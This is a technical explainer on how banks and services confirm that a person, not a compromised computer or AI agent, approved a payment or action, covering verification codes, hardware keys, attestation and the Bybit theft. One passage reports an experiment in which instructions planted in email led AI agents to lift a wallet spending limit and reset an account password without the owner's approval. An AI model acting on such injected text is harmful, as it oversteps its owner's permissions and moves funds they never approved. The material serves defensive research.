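So far, the customer has been honest. But a customer may give an agent the means to approve payments by itself, because they are tired of confirming them, because the agent talked them into it, or because they want to be able to blame the agent later. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the guarantee. A device provides the *weak* version if the theorem's conditions hold only while the customer uses it as intended, and the *strong* version if they hold whatever the customer does with it.

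Which version is possible depends largely on the signing key. If the device can't provide an attestation, the bank can't tell whether the key is in the device or the agent already has it, so even the weak version fails. If the bank has an attestation but the customer can copy the key, the weak version is possible. For example, many cryptocurrency wallets can display a recovery phrase, a list of words from which another device can rebuild the keys. A customer who gives the agent these words lets it sign as the wallet, and the bank can't tell the agent's signatures from the wallet's. The strong version requires an attestation that the device created the key and that nobody can extract it.

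The strong version also fails if the device's settings let the customer switch off the fingerprint check, register a second device that the agent controls, or, where approval relies on secret codes, mirror the display to the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues report that their prototype, Countersign, achieves the strong version on phones and hardware wallets, although on iPhones they have to assume that the operating system is intact.

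Even the strong version doesn't make anyone read the prompts. A customer could pass every code to the agent by hand, and each one would count as an approval under the model, because the customer saw the request and acted on it. But if the bank holds a valid proof for the payment to the stranger, the customer cannot plausibly claim that the agent hijacked the approval.

The model leaves two ways round this. A customer could build a machine that presses the button, but Breckenridge and colleagues assume that agents cannot physically operate devices. They also point out that a customer could not easily claim to have set up such a machine unknowingly. A customer could also lend the device to another person, which only a biometric check at every approval would prevent.

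## Verification codes

In the channel theorem's code-based protocol, the device records each code together with one payment. Most codes that people type or compare are not linked to a particular payment in this way. Four kinds are in common use, and a correct code is evidence of something different for each kind.

| Code | What a correct code shows | How an attacker can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
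| One-time password | Whoever entered it has a secret or can read a message | Persuade the person to pass the code on |
| Number matched between two screens | The phone prompt and the login screen belong to the same request | Show the person the number from the attacker's own login |
| Code computed from the payment | Someone with the card or device approved this payee and amount | Persuade the person to enter the attacker's account number |
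| Short string that compares keys | Nobody exchanged the keys on their way between two devices | Guess the string, or hope that the person overlooks a difference |

### One-time passwords

An authenticator app shares a secret key *K* with the service, usually from a QR code the user scanned during setup. The app produces a code at time *t*, in seconds, as follows.

1. It divides *t* by 30 and rounds down, which gives a counter that changes every half minute.
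2. It computes a keyed digest of the counter, which nobody can compute without *K*.
3. It shortens the result to six digits:

code = Shorten(HMAC(*K*, ⌊*t*/30⌋))

HMAC is a standard keyed digest. The service repeats the calculation with its own copy of *K* and compares the results. Clocks drift, so many services also accept the codes from the 30-second periods just before and after the current one. A random guess then has about a three in a million chance of being accepted, so guessing is unlikely to succeed if the service limits the number of attempts.

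For a code sent by text message or email, the service generates a random number, sends it and waits for someone to enter it. This method uses no shared key. A correct code shows only that the person entering it could read the message or got the code from someone who could.

Neither kind of code depends on the payment, so malware on the laptop can use the code for a different payment, as it can with a code from a printed list. Kodathala and colleagues object to one-time codes for AI agents for the same reason, since an attacker can attach the code to any action.

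### Numbers that link two screens

Many login apps show a prompt on the user's phone with buttons to approve or refuse the login. If an attacker who knows the password logs in at the same moment as the account's owner, the owner's phone shows two prompts that often differ only in the location they display. *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in Just Tap Push based Authentication* (2023) points out that this location is too coarse to help and that attackers can fake it.

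*Number matching* links the prompt to one login.

1. The login screen displays a number, such as 42.
2. The prompt on the phone asks for the number.
3. The user reads 42 from the login screen and types it into the phone.
4. The service lets in only the login that displayed 42.

With number matching, the number for an attacker's login appears on the attacker's screen, so the account owner cannot approve the login by reflex. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends the method against floods of login prompts, but only for organisations that cannot yet use phishing-resistant login. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, argues that sending many prompts achieves little because each has new numbers that the user does not know.

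The arithmetic mostly supports this. If a user types two random digits in response to a prompt they did not start, they match the attacker's number once in 100 tries. The chance of at least one match in 20 prompts is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%, and it takes 69 prompts to reach an even chance. Few people would guess that often when they could refuse. The odds are much worse if the app offers a choice of three numbers to save typing. A random tap then succeeds one time in three, and five prompts give the attacker an 87% chance.

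Some less demanding systems display a code on both screens and have the user press Approve if the codes match. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, tested this method with 65 people. Each participant logged in 24 times, half of them on a computer with the phone beside it and half on the phone alone. The codes differed in 12 of the logins. For example, the login screen might display L1BO while the phone displayed JX0E.

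Participants approved about 49.5% of the logins whose codes did not match. They approved 98.5% of the genuine logins on the computer and 95.8% on the phone. Six-character codes did no better than four-character codes, and using one screen or two made no significant difference.

The researchers explained the method beforehand and told participants they could refuse anything suspicious. Half the logins were attacks, far more than people encounter in ordinary life, where a long run of matching codes would probably make them less attentive. However, participants used invented accounts and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful. The exact rate may not carry over to real accounts, but a method that fails half the time under these conditions offers weak protection. Requiring people to type the number avoids this particular failure, because someone who has not looked at the login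 screen has no number to type.

### The binding message in CIBA

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for sending approval requests to a phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the device where a person uses a service from the device where they give consent.

1. The customer enters their username on a shop's website.
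2. The shop contacts the customer's identity provider, which may be a bank, directly and not through the customer's browser.
3. The provider sends a request to the customer's phone.
4. The customer identifies themselves to the phone and approves.
5. The provider tells the shop that it may proceed.

These steps don't connect the two devices, so the customer has to judge whether the request on the phone came from the shop on the laptop. The standard therefore lets the shop add a *binding message*, a short text such as "K7-42" that both screens display. If someone else starts a purchase in the customer's name, the phone displays a text that isn't on the customer's laptop.

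The binding message has the weakness that Jubur and colleagues measured, because the customer can press Approve without comparing anything. The shop also chooses the text, so a dishonest shop can write anything.

ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the message in its rules for sharing personal details and uses it to state the purpose of the request. Knowing the purpose helps a person decide whether to share their details. It is less useful for matching the screens, since two requests with the same purpose can have the same text. A message with both a purpose and a new number for each request would help with both.

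### Codes computed from the payment

Some banks give customers a small card reader with a keypad and a display but no connection to the laptop. It works much like the trusted device with a screen in Basin and colleagues' protocol, except that the customer types the payment into it. To pay Alice, the customer uses it roughly as follows.

1. They insert their bank card and enter the PIN.
2. They type Alice's account number and the amount into the reader.
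3. The chip on the card computes a keyed digest of both, together with a counter that prevents reuse. The reader displays part of the result, perhaps eight digits.
4. The customer copies the digits into the laptop, which sends them to the bank to check.

If malware has changed the payee or the amount, the bank computes a different code and the payment fails. A guess at an eight-digit code has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right. European payment rules require this kind of link between the code and the payment.

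The reader protects the numbers the customer types, but the customer also needs to know what those numbers mean. If the reader's display asks only for "number 1" and "number 2", malware can show a message on the laptop asking the customer to test the reader by typing a "security number", which is really the stranger's account number. A reader that displays "payee's account" and "amount in euros" makes this trick much harder. If designers save typing by including only the last four digits of the account number, an attacker who controls an account with the same last four digits could receive the money.

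This method suits payments because two numbers describe most of what matters in a payment. An AI agent's actions often have more parts. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, an agent emails a report to the user's boss, as asked, but also sends a hidden copy to an attacker. A code computed only from the visible recipient would still be correct for that email.

### Short strings that compare keys

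When a customer enrols a phone with a bank, the phone sends the bank its public key. An attacker on the network can replace the key with their own and later sign payments as the customer. The phone and the bank could both display a digest of the key for the customer to compare, but a full digest is long. Vaudenay's *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (2005) puts the length at 160 bits, or 16 short English words.

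Cutting the digest to 20 bits would make it as short as a six-digit code, but useless. There are only about a million 20-bit strings, so an attacker can generate keys until one has the right short digest. This takes about a million attempts on average, which a computer can finish before anyone compares the digests.

Vaudenay's protocol gets the same security from a short string by forcing the attacker to rely on chance. It uses a *commitment*, which fixes a value without revealing it. To commit to a value *R*, a device picks a long random number *e* and sends the digest of *R* and *e* together. Nobody can work out *R* from the digest, because *e* is too long to guess. Later the device opens the commitment by revealing *R* and *e*. It cannot substitute a different *R*, because the digest would not match.

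Suppose the customer enrols the phone at a terminal in the bank's branch, over the branch's wireless network.

1. The phone picks a random 20-bit value *R*ₚ. It sends the terminal its public key and a commitment that covers both the key and *R*ₚ.
2. The terminal picks its own random value *R*ₜ and sends it to the phone.
3. The phone opens its commitment, and the terminal learns *R*ₚ.
4. The phone displays *R*ₚ ⊕ *R*ₜ, where ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The customer types this string into the terminal, which checks it against its own result.

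### Why the commitment has to come first

Without the commitment, the phone would send *R*ₚ openly in the first step. The attacker could then swap the keys and adjust the random values so that the strings still agree:

1. The attacker intercepts the phone's message and sends the terminal a false key with an invented value *A*.
2. The terminal replies with *R*ₜ, and from now on it expects the string *A* ⊕ *R*ₜ.
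3. The attacker sends the phone the value *B* = *R*ₚ ⊕ *A* ⊕ *R*ₜ in place of *R*ₜ.
4. The phone displays *R*ₚ ⊕ *B*. The two copies of *R*ₚ cancel, which leaves *A* ⊕ *R*ₜ, exactly what the terminal expects.

This attack always works, however long the string is. The commitment prevents it because the attacker needs *R*ₚ to calculate *B*, and the phone does not reveal *R*ₚ until it has received *B*.

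The attacker could instead complete the exchange with the phone first, which reveals *R*ₚ. But then *B* is already fixed, and the attacker must commit to *A* before the terminal picks *R*ₜ. In either order, the attacker makes the last choice without knowing one of the random values. Vaudenay proves that, for a *k*-bit string, a single attempt succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ plus a negligible chance of breaking the commitment.

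### The odds with a 20-bit string

A single attempt against a 20-bit string has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success. Twenty separate attempts give the attacker a chance of about 1 in 52,000, compared with 18% for 20 guesses at a two-digit number. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (2025), a later paper on the same model, also uses 20 bits as its example and lists device pairing as a use.

An attacker is more likely to succeed if they can combine strings from different runs of the protocol. Vaudenay assumes that an attacker can delay or replay the string between devices, as with a voicemail message, so a string from one run may match another run. With *a* runs on one side and *b* on the other, the attacker's chance can rise to *ab*/2ᵏ. With three runs on each side and a 15-bit string, it can reach 9 in 32,768, close to a thief's chance of guessing a four-digit bank PIN in three tries.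 With a 20-bit string, about 1,000 runs on each side give the attacker a fair chance. Vaudenay calculates that a network of a million devices, each running the protocol up to about 1,000 times, needs 50 bits, or five short words. Customers rarely enrol a phone, so the shorter strings are reasonable for enrolment.

These odds assume that people notice every difference. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) tested how well people compare full key digests. Participants saw matching pairs, random pairs and pairs with few differences, like those an attacker might prepare. The researchers estimated that an attacker would succeed 13.2% of the time with digests of one line, 30.9% with two lines and 43.5% with three. These figures leave out inattentive people, because the study excluded anyone who accepted a random pair. Participants tended to decide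 as soon as they saw a difference, so random pairs took the least time. Small differences were probably easier to miss in longer digests.

Vaudenay's protocol avoids most of this problem because the attacker cannot search for a similar-looking string, but near matches still occur by chance. For any six-digit string, 54 others differ in exactly one digit, so a person who overlooks any single wrong digit raises the attacker's odds from one in a million to 55 in a million. If the person presses "They match" without looking, the attacker always succeeds, which is a good reason to have people type the string, as in the branch example.

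Social pressure can also distort the comparison. *The Effect of Visual Noise on The Completion of Security Critical Tasks* (2014) reviews an experiment in which groups of up to six people connected their devices. Some participants knowingly misreported the string they saw to agree with the majority.

A matching string shows that the terminal has the phone's real key. It doesn't approve a payment, and it doesn't protect against a malicious phone or terminal.

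### Relaying a genuine code

The main objection to one-time passwords and number matching is that an attacker does not have to guess a code if its owner hands it over.

The IETF guidance *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, by Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, describes the simplest version. An attacker with a stolen password starts a login, and the service sends a six-digit code to the owner's phone. The attacker then calls the owner, claims to be from the support desk and asks them to read back the code. The message is real and arrives when the caller predicted, which makes the story more believable.

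A fake website can do the same without a phone call by passing everything to the real service. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) notes that a person who is trying to log in will willingly help an attacker in this position, and that a prompt on the phone doesn't prevent this either. The person expects a prompt at that moment and approves it.

Number matching fails in the same way. When the attacker's login displays 42, the fake site also displays 42, and the victim types it into the phone. ServiceNow's *Defeating MFA “Number Challenges” through Phishing* (2023) reports research into such attacks, and Jubur and colleagues say that the version in which users pick the right number from a list is also vulnerable.

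A short expiry time makes little difference, because a program can relay a code within a second. Codes and matched numbers still require the attacker to contact the victim during the login, which stops someone who has only a list of stolen passwords. This helps against careless attackers but does little against organised groups, who automate the contact.

An attacker gains much less by relaying a code from a bank's card reader. The code works for only one payee and one amount, so the attacker has to persuade the customer to type the attacker's account number into the reader. An eavesdropper gains nothing from a short authentication string, because its security doesn't depend on secrecy and it matches only the keys in that exchange.

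### Requests that someone else started

Televisions and meeting-room screens have no convenient keyboard, so many services let people log in on them using another device. The television requests a code from the service and displays it. The user opens the service's website on a phone, enters the code, logs in and approves the login on the television. The television, which checks every few seconds for this approval, then receives an *access token*, a piece of data that gives access to the account without a password.

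The attack that Kasselman and colleagues call *cross-device consent phishing* uses every step of this procedure as designed.

1. The attacker's computer, which poses as a television or similar device, asks the service for a code.
2. The attacker emails the code to the victim with a pretext, such as a warning that their files will be deleted within 24 hours.
3. The victim opens the service's real website, enters the code, passes every login check and approves.
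4. The service sends the access token to the attacker's computer.

The attacker never learns a password. The website is genuine, so checking the address doesn't help, and the victim wrongly believes they made the request themselves. Codes on physical objects have the same weakness. In another example from the guidance, a thief copies the QR code from one rental bicycle onto a second one. When a customer scans the copied code and pays, the first bicycle unlocks for the thief.

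Attackers have used the method widely. Microsoft (2025) described a campaign by a group it calls Storm-2372, active since August 2024, with lures that resembled WhatsApp, Signal and Microsoft Teams. Its targets included governments and defence, health and energy organisations. In 2026 criminals could rent the whole attack as a service called EvilTokens. Microsoft ranks it among the top phishing services in *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026). Heaton (2026) reports in *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger* that it cost 1,500 dollars plus 500 a month, and that its customers broke into more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations in seven months. The service included an AI assistant that searched stolen mailboxes for the people who approve payments.

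Microsoft and its partners disrupted EvilTokens in September, but the attacks continued. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026), which summarises findings by the security company Huntress, describes a November campaign in which attackers used the tokens to register 468 false devices under 326 Microsoft 365 accounts at 305 organisations. Changing the password did not remove the attackers, because their access came from the registered device. An administrator had to delete the device.

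Kasselman and colleagues list 17 countermeasures and explain the limits of each. Codes that expire quickly stop an attacker from sending one code to thousands of people, but attackers respond by requesting the code only after the victim has clicked a link. Clear wording helps if it names the requesting device and tells people to refuse requests they did not start. Even so, they say trained users may be practically unable to tell a well-designed attack from a normal login.

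Measures that stop the attacker from starting a request are stronger. A bank can refuse to send a payment request to the phone until the customer has logged in on the laptop with a phishing-resistant method. A company can accept such requests only from devices it has registered, or block this kind of login altogether if nobody needs it.

The guidance also recommends checking that the two devices are close together, preferably over Bluetooth during a passkey login. An attacker in another country cannot pass the Bluetooth check, but cruder checks based on internet addresses or reported location are easy to fool. The IETF ranks passkeys with Bluetooth first, then CIBA, then the code-based login used by televisions, which it advises against for anything sensitive. However, a proximity check does not protect against a malicious program on the customer's own laptop, because the laptop is close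 to the phone.

### Codes that an AI agent can read

A code sent by email is meant to show that a person took part, but it does so only if that person alone can open the inbox. Many people now give an AI agent access to their email, which lets the agent read the code too.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested this with a cryptocurrency wallet that limited an agent's spending to 10 dollars. Raising the limit required a code sent to the owner's email address. The researchers planted malicious instructions in the owner's email, then asked agents based on ten language models, released between April and July 2026, to summarise it. In 50 runs with each model, agents based on seven of the ten removed the limit at least once without the owner's approval. In a similar test, agents based on five of the models used an emailed code to reset the password of a shopping account. Agents based on Anthropic's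 Claude models never did either. The wallet's provider has since warned in its documentation against giving agents access to email.

A more resistant model lowers the risk, but the emailed code does not contribute to that improvement and would not stop an attacker who succeeded in steering the agent. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same test to every approval method, which is independent of the agent only if the agent cannot reach it. An authenticator app fails if its secret key is in a password manager the agent can open, and text messages fail if they also appear on the agent's computer.

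Sending the code to a phone that the agent cannot read makes the agent wait for the person. But unless the phone computes the code from the action, the agent can still use the code for a different action.

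## Separate devices and keys held in hardware

Besides receiving a code, a separate device can store a signing key, display the payment on its own screen, and sign only after someone presses its button. Few devices in common use do all three, and the best-known security keys have no screen.

### Independent factors

In security engineering, a *factor* is a piece of evidence that someone is who they claim to be, such as a password or a phone. Two factors are better than one only if an attacker who gets the first doesn't get the second along with it. Kodathala and colleagues note that a password and a one-time code typed into the same phishing page amount to a single factor against the page's owner.

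An *independent factor* is one that an attacker who controls the requesting process cannot read, forge, answer or replay. The attacker must also be unable to alter the description the person sees or use the person's answer for a different action. An agent with access to the inbox can read an emailed code, and an agent that finds a signing key in a file can forge approvals. An agent can also answer a question that appears in its own chat window, or replay an approval that a bank failed to cancel after use.

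The attacker can reach the computer the agent runs on and every credential stored there, so a signing key on the customer's laptop can fail the test in several ways. If the key is an ordinary file, the agent can copy it. A security chip prevents copying, but if the chip signs for any program in the customer's account, the agent can ask it for a signature. Requiring a fingerprint each time is much better, because software cannot supply one. But an attacker with full control of the laptop can wait until the customer touches the sensor for another reason, such as opening a password manager, and then give the chip the payment to the stranger to sign.

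An attacker who hasn't broken into the operating system cannot make this last exchange. That may be why a second device made no measurable difference in Kodathala and colleagues' experiments.

Moving the key to a phone makes it independent of the laptop, as long as the laptop doesn't also have a copy. Many phones and browsers copy passkeys between a person's devices so that losing one device doesn't lock them out, and the laptop may be one of those devices.

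### What a security key signs

FIDO2 is a set of standards for logging in with key pairs instead of passwords. A FIDO2 security key is a small device, usually with a USB plug and a touch sensor, that creates and stores the private keys. A passkey on a phone works in much the same way. Once the customer has registered the key with the bank, an approval works as follows.

1. The bank sends the browser a *challenge*, normally a fresh random value.
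2. The browser puts the challenge and the address of the website into a record called the client data, and sends the key a digest of that record.
3. The key's light flashes, and the customer touches the sensor.
4. The key adds some data of its own: a digest of the bank's domain name, a counter, and marks that record whether someone touched the sensor and whether the key checked a PIN or fingerprint.
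5. The key signs both parts, and the browser sends the result to the bank.

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ H(client data))

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data, and the authenticator data is what the key added in step 4. The bank verifies the signature with the public key and checks that the client data contains the bank's challenge and address.

Tying the signature to the site's address defeats phishing, because a fake site cannot get a signature valid for the bank's address from an honest browser. The protection works even if the customer doesn't notice the site is fake.

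When a customer approves a payment with a passkey, the bank can use a digest of the amount, the payee and a nonce as the challenge, as Kodathala and colleagues do. The signature then covers only that payment. However, an ordinary security key cannot show the customer the challenge, because it has no screen and receives only a digest of it.

Suppose the customer's laptop is compromised and the customer wants to log in to their email. Malware submits a payment of 5,000 euros to a stranger, receives the bank's challenge, and passes it to the key in place of the email service's challenge. It can also write the bank's address into the client data, because it controls the browser. The key's light flashes as expected, and the customer touches the sensor, which approves the payment. The email login fails, so the customer touches the sensor again, and this time the login works.

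Like any confirm button, the sensor conveys only one bit. A PIN or fingerprint makes it clearer who agreed, but gives no more information about what they agreed to.

### Attestation and keys that cannot leave

The bank sees only a public key and signatures, so it needs an attestation to know that the private key is in a particular kind of device and not in a file that the agent created.

A manufacturer typically builds an attestation key into each device or batch of devices and certifies it with a closely guarded root key. When the device creates a new key for the bank, it signs a statement about that key with the attestation key. The bank checks the chain of signatures back to the root key, whose public half the manufacturer publishes. The statement can include whether the new key can leave the device, which program may use it, and whether each use requires a fingerprint.

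Breckenridge and colleagues call a key *encumbered* if its owner cannot let an agent impersonate the device, either by copying the key or by registering a second device.

Attestation works only for keys that the device creates itself. An authenticator app's secret comes from the service in a QR code, so malware on the laptop displaying the code may have copied the secret before the phone scanned it, and nothing the phone signs later can rule that out.

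### How common devices compare

Breckenridge and colleagues classify devices by display, input and key, then use their channel theorem to work out which ones let a service verify a person's approval despite a compromised computer. They call the guarantee strong if it holds whatever the owner does with the device, and weak if it holds only when the owner uses the device as intended.

| Device | Display | Input | Key | Guarantee |
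|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token that banks and companies issue | Shows the action on its own screen | PIN on its own keypad | Attested and encumbered | Strong |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Shows the action on its own screen | Buttons or touchscreen out of the computer's reach | Attested and encumbered | Strong |
| Phone with the Countersign app | Shows the action, but other apps may read it | Fingerprint or face | Attested and encumbered | Strong, on an iPhone only if the operating system is intact |
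| Bank card reader | Shows what the customer typed and a code | Its own keypad | Placed in the card by the bank, but the customer can lend it | Weak |
| Push-approval app | Shows the request, but other apps may read it | Fingerprint or face, at the strictest settings | Encumbered, but without an attestation the service can check | Neither |
| World app, which confirms that a user is a unique person | Shows a description that its proof does not cover | Tap on the screen | Attested and encumbered, if the service requires it | Neither |
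| FIDO2 security key | None | Touch | Attested and encumbered | Neither |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Shows a code but no action | Code typed into the computer | Shared secret that can be copied | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | Shows a code that an agent may read | Code typed into the computer | None | Neither |

"Neither" covers very different devices. A security key resists phishing far better than a texted code and may be the best choice in the table against a fake website. The key is in the lower half because the test assumes an attacker who controls the computer.

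The Talisman uses the same login standards as an ordinary security key, but the bank encodes the action in the challenge, and the device displays that action before asking for the PIN. Adding a screen and a keypad therefore moves a device from the bottom group to the top one.

The bank card reader has a good display and keypad, and its key never leaves the card. The bank doesn't need a manufacturer's attestation, because it wrote the key into the card and delivered the card without involving the laptop. The reader still provides only the weak guarantee, because the customer can leave the card in a reader connected to the laptop and tell the agent the PIN. The agent can then produce codes without asking the customer, and the bank cannot distinguish them from codes the customer approved.

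Push-approval apps such as Duo Mobile come close to the strong guarantee. They usually keep a private key in the phone's secure hardware, and Duo lets a service send any action for approval. But the customer activates the app with a code that appears on the laptop, so an agent that reads the code can enrol a key of its own. Unofficial programs have enrolled in place of Duo's app. Recent Android versions seem to send an attestation to Duo, though the service that requested the approval receives no evidence of it. The service could still get the strong guarantee on Android if it trusted Duo to check the phone, display the right text and report the answer honestly, but it would have no proof to show anyone else.

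### Countersign on three devices

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to find out whether ordinary consumer devices could provide the strong guarantee. The server's core is about 1,000 lines long, and each app's core is about 150. Each app creates a key during enrolment and sends the service an attestation. Later it displays the requested action, waits for confirmation, and signs the exact text on the screen. The researchers tested Countersign on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex.

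On Android, the signing key is kept in an isolated part of the main processor or in a separate security chip. The attestation confirms that every signature requires a fingerprint or similar check, so the service need not rely on the app to enforce this. But the secure hardware receives confirmation only that the check succeeded, not of what was on the screen. To connect the check to what the person saw, the service relies on Google's Play Integrity, which reports whether the phone runs an unmodified version of Android and the genuine app. Countersign requests a new report with every approval. It also blocks overlays and checks that nothing covers its window when the person answers.

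The service must therefore trust Google's root key and servers, the secure hardware and Android itself. Play Integrity reports the state of the system when the phone started. An attacker who breaks into the core of Android afterwards can remain undetected until the next restart. The attacker could show the person "500 euros to Alice" while using their fingerprint to approve something else.

The iPhone version of Countersign requires more trust. Apple's equivalent check confirms that the app and the device are genuine, but not that the operating system is unmodified. Apple's attested keys also cannot require Face ID, so Countersign creates a second key that does and uses the attested key to certify it. The service can tell which app created the second key, but has to trust the app about the Face ID requirement. Apple issues the attestation only once, so a break-in after enrolment could go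 unnoticed. One advantage is that iPhone apps cannot draw over one another, so Countersign needs no defence against overlays.

The Ledger version does not depend on a phone's operating system. A *hardware wallet* such as a Ledger is a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys and signs transactions. Its secure chip also holds a separate key that nobody can export, and adds the calling app's identity to every signature made with that key. The agent cannot run code on the device, so it cannot read or change the screen. The service has to trust Ledger's hardware, firmware and root key, as well as the Countersign app. No app that Ledger currently ships offers this kind of approval, and the customer has to own a dedicated device.

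### Android Protected Confirmation

Phones once had a feature, Android Protected Confirmation, that removed the operating system from this list. Google introduced it with Android 9 in 2018, first on the Pixel 3. Danisevskis (2018), in *Android Protected Confirmation*, described it as the first major mobile programming interface to carry out critical transactions entirely outside the main operating system. A small program in the processor's protected area displayed the prompt and received the answer. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the design was meant to remain secure even if an attacker had compromised Android's core.

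Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* sets out the procedure, with a payment of 500 dollars as its example.

1. The bank's app creates a signing key that works only for confirmed prompts and sends the bank an attestation of this.
2. For each payment, the bank supplies a nonce.
3. The app requests a prompt with the text "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?"
4. The protected program takes over the screen and displays the text.
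5. If the person agrees, it returns a record that contains the text and the nonce, which the app has the special key sign.
6. The bank checks the signature, the nonce and the text.

The app writes the text, so the protection depends on the last check. If malware changed the recipient from Jordan to a stranger, the person would see the stranger's name. If malware displayed "Confirm your login?" instead of the payment prompt, the bank would receive a correctly signed login confirmation and would have to reject it. The signed record can also include payment details that never appeared on the screen, and Google warned banks not to assume that those details matched the displayed text.

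According to 9to5Google, the person double-pressed the power button to confirm or pressed volume up to cancel. The Android Open Source Project required manufacturers to ensure that no component controlled by Android's core could send a signal on the wire of a physical confirmation button. The prompt had to ignore input for at least a second after it appeared, which gave people time to react if they weren't expecting it. If the full text did not fit on the screen, the phone had to cancel the request. The rules also prohibited rotating the screen, because that could move the text away from the correct button.

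Google presented partners that wanted the feature for high-stakes uses. Royal Bank of Canada planned to use it for money transfers between people. Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, demonstrated a test system in which patients used their phones to confirm a dose.

Hardly anyone adopted Android Protected Confirmation. ROSS (2024), in *Google actually quietly killed Android's built-in secure transaction protection mechanism*, reported that Google had dropped the feature the month before and that only Pixel phones supported it. The Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation* gives the reasons. Each manufacturer had to write and maintain its own display code for the protected area because there was no common version. App developers also had other ways to check a user's intent, such as keys that require a fingerprint. According to the note, these are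 "less secure than Trusted UI, but are more wide-spread".

The feature was withdrawn inconsistently. A code change preserved by OmniROM, a variant of Android, removed a deprecation notice, describing it as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, last updated in February 2026, still explains how to use the feature without mentioning that it is obsolete. Developers have to check whether each phone supports the prompts.

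The feature failed commercially, but none of these accounts reports that anyone broke it. Breckenridge and colleagues want mobile operating systems to offer something like it again, so that Countersign would no longer have to rely on Android to display prompts accurately. Paying for the display code is still the obstacle. Banks gain little from a protected prompt that few of their customers' phones can show, so few banks use it, which leaves manufacturers with little to gain from offering it.

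### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than 1.4 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though the people who approved the transaction used hardware wallets. The money was in an account on the Ethereum blockchain controlled by a *smart contract*, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract released money only after at least three authorised people had signed. The signers used the website of Safe{Wallet}, a widely used service for such accounts.

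Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the deception from the altered website code.

1. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to change a script on the website. The script behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.
2. A Bybit signer opened what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts.
3. When the signer went to sign, the script saved a copy of the transfer, replaced its recipient, its instructions and its type, and sent the replacement to be signed.
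4. The signer approved the request, and the wallet signed the replacement.
5. The script restored the original details on the website but kept the new signature, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
6. With three signatures, the attackers submitted the replacement to the blockchain themselves.

The replacement made Bybit's account run a function from the attackers' contract as if it were part of the account's own program. The function was called "transfer" and had the same form as an ordinary token transfer, with an amount of zero, but instead of sending money it overwrote the stored address of the program that governed the account. The attackers' program then controlled the account, and they emptied it. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that investigators linked the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

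According to CertiK, a blockchain security company, Bybit's chief executive said that the website displayed a legitimate transaction while the malicious data went to the Ledger. The thieves did not need to steal a private key or forge a signature. Three people with independent keys on three devices should have been hard to fool, but all three got their description of the transaction from the same website.

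The script could not alter what the wallets' own screens showed, so those screens could have exposed the substitution. Some wallets support EIP-712, a format that divides a message into named fields. Their screens would have shown the replacement's recipient, its instructions as a long string of letters and digits, and an operation type of 1 instead of the 0 used for a routine transfer. On other wallets, signers have to approve data they cannot read, which is known as *blind signing*.

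Rivas and colleagues conclude that a careful check of the instructions and the operation type could have prevented the theft, but they acknowledge that the difference was easy to miss. The data were not readable, and Bybit had approved a similar transaction with operation type 1 on 14 January, so a rule against approving that type would have blocked legitimate work.

This outcome is consistent with the channel theorem, which guarantees that the person received the request and agreed to it. A signer who looks at an unreadable string and presses the button has done both. A protected screen helps only if its contents let the person recognise a wrong payment. Rivas and colleagues therefore recommend a simpler contract that can make transfers but cannot run outside code. Bybit did not need to run outside code for its usual transfers, and the simpler contract could not have carried out the attackers'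 request, whatever the signers approved.

### Signing a readable description

The industry's main response has been to make hardware wallets describe transactions in sentences. On 12 May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation and a group of wallet developers and security firms launched a standard for this. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) presents the standard partly as an answer to the Bybit theft. Ledger had started the project in 2023 and handed it to the foundation on the day of the launch.

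As Unchained explains, the standard uses descriptions in a format called ERC-7730 to specify how a wallet turns a contract's raw data into readable text, and ERC-8176 lets independent reviewers sign a statement that a description is accurate. Anyone can submit descriptions to a public registry, and each wallet has its own set of trusted reviewers. The descriptions are separate from the contracts, so they also work for contracts already in use.

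The Bybit transaction shows why the description has to belong to the particular contract that will run. A wallet that went only by the form of the function would have displayed a harmless-sounding transfer of zero tokens. No honest reviewer would have approved a reassuring description of the attackers' contract, so the wallet could have warned that none existed. Signers might still have ignored the warning if they often saw it for genuine transactions. They will see it often as long as many honest contracts have no description, and Four Pillars, a research firm, notes that coverage relies on voluntary participation.

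Displaying readable text also creates more opportunities for bugs in the wallet's software. In August 2026, Ledger (2026) disclosed a flaw in its Ethereum app that affected lists of more than 255 operations. The app stored the list's length in a field that restarted at 0 after 255, so a list of 257 operations was recorded as having length 257 − 256 = 1. The device displayed only the last operation, but the person's approval covered all 257.

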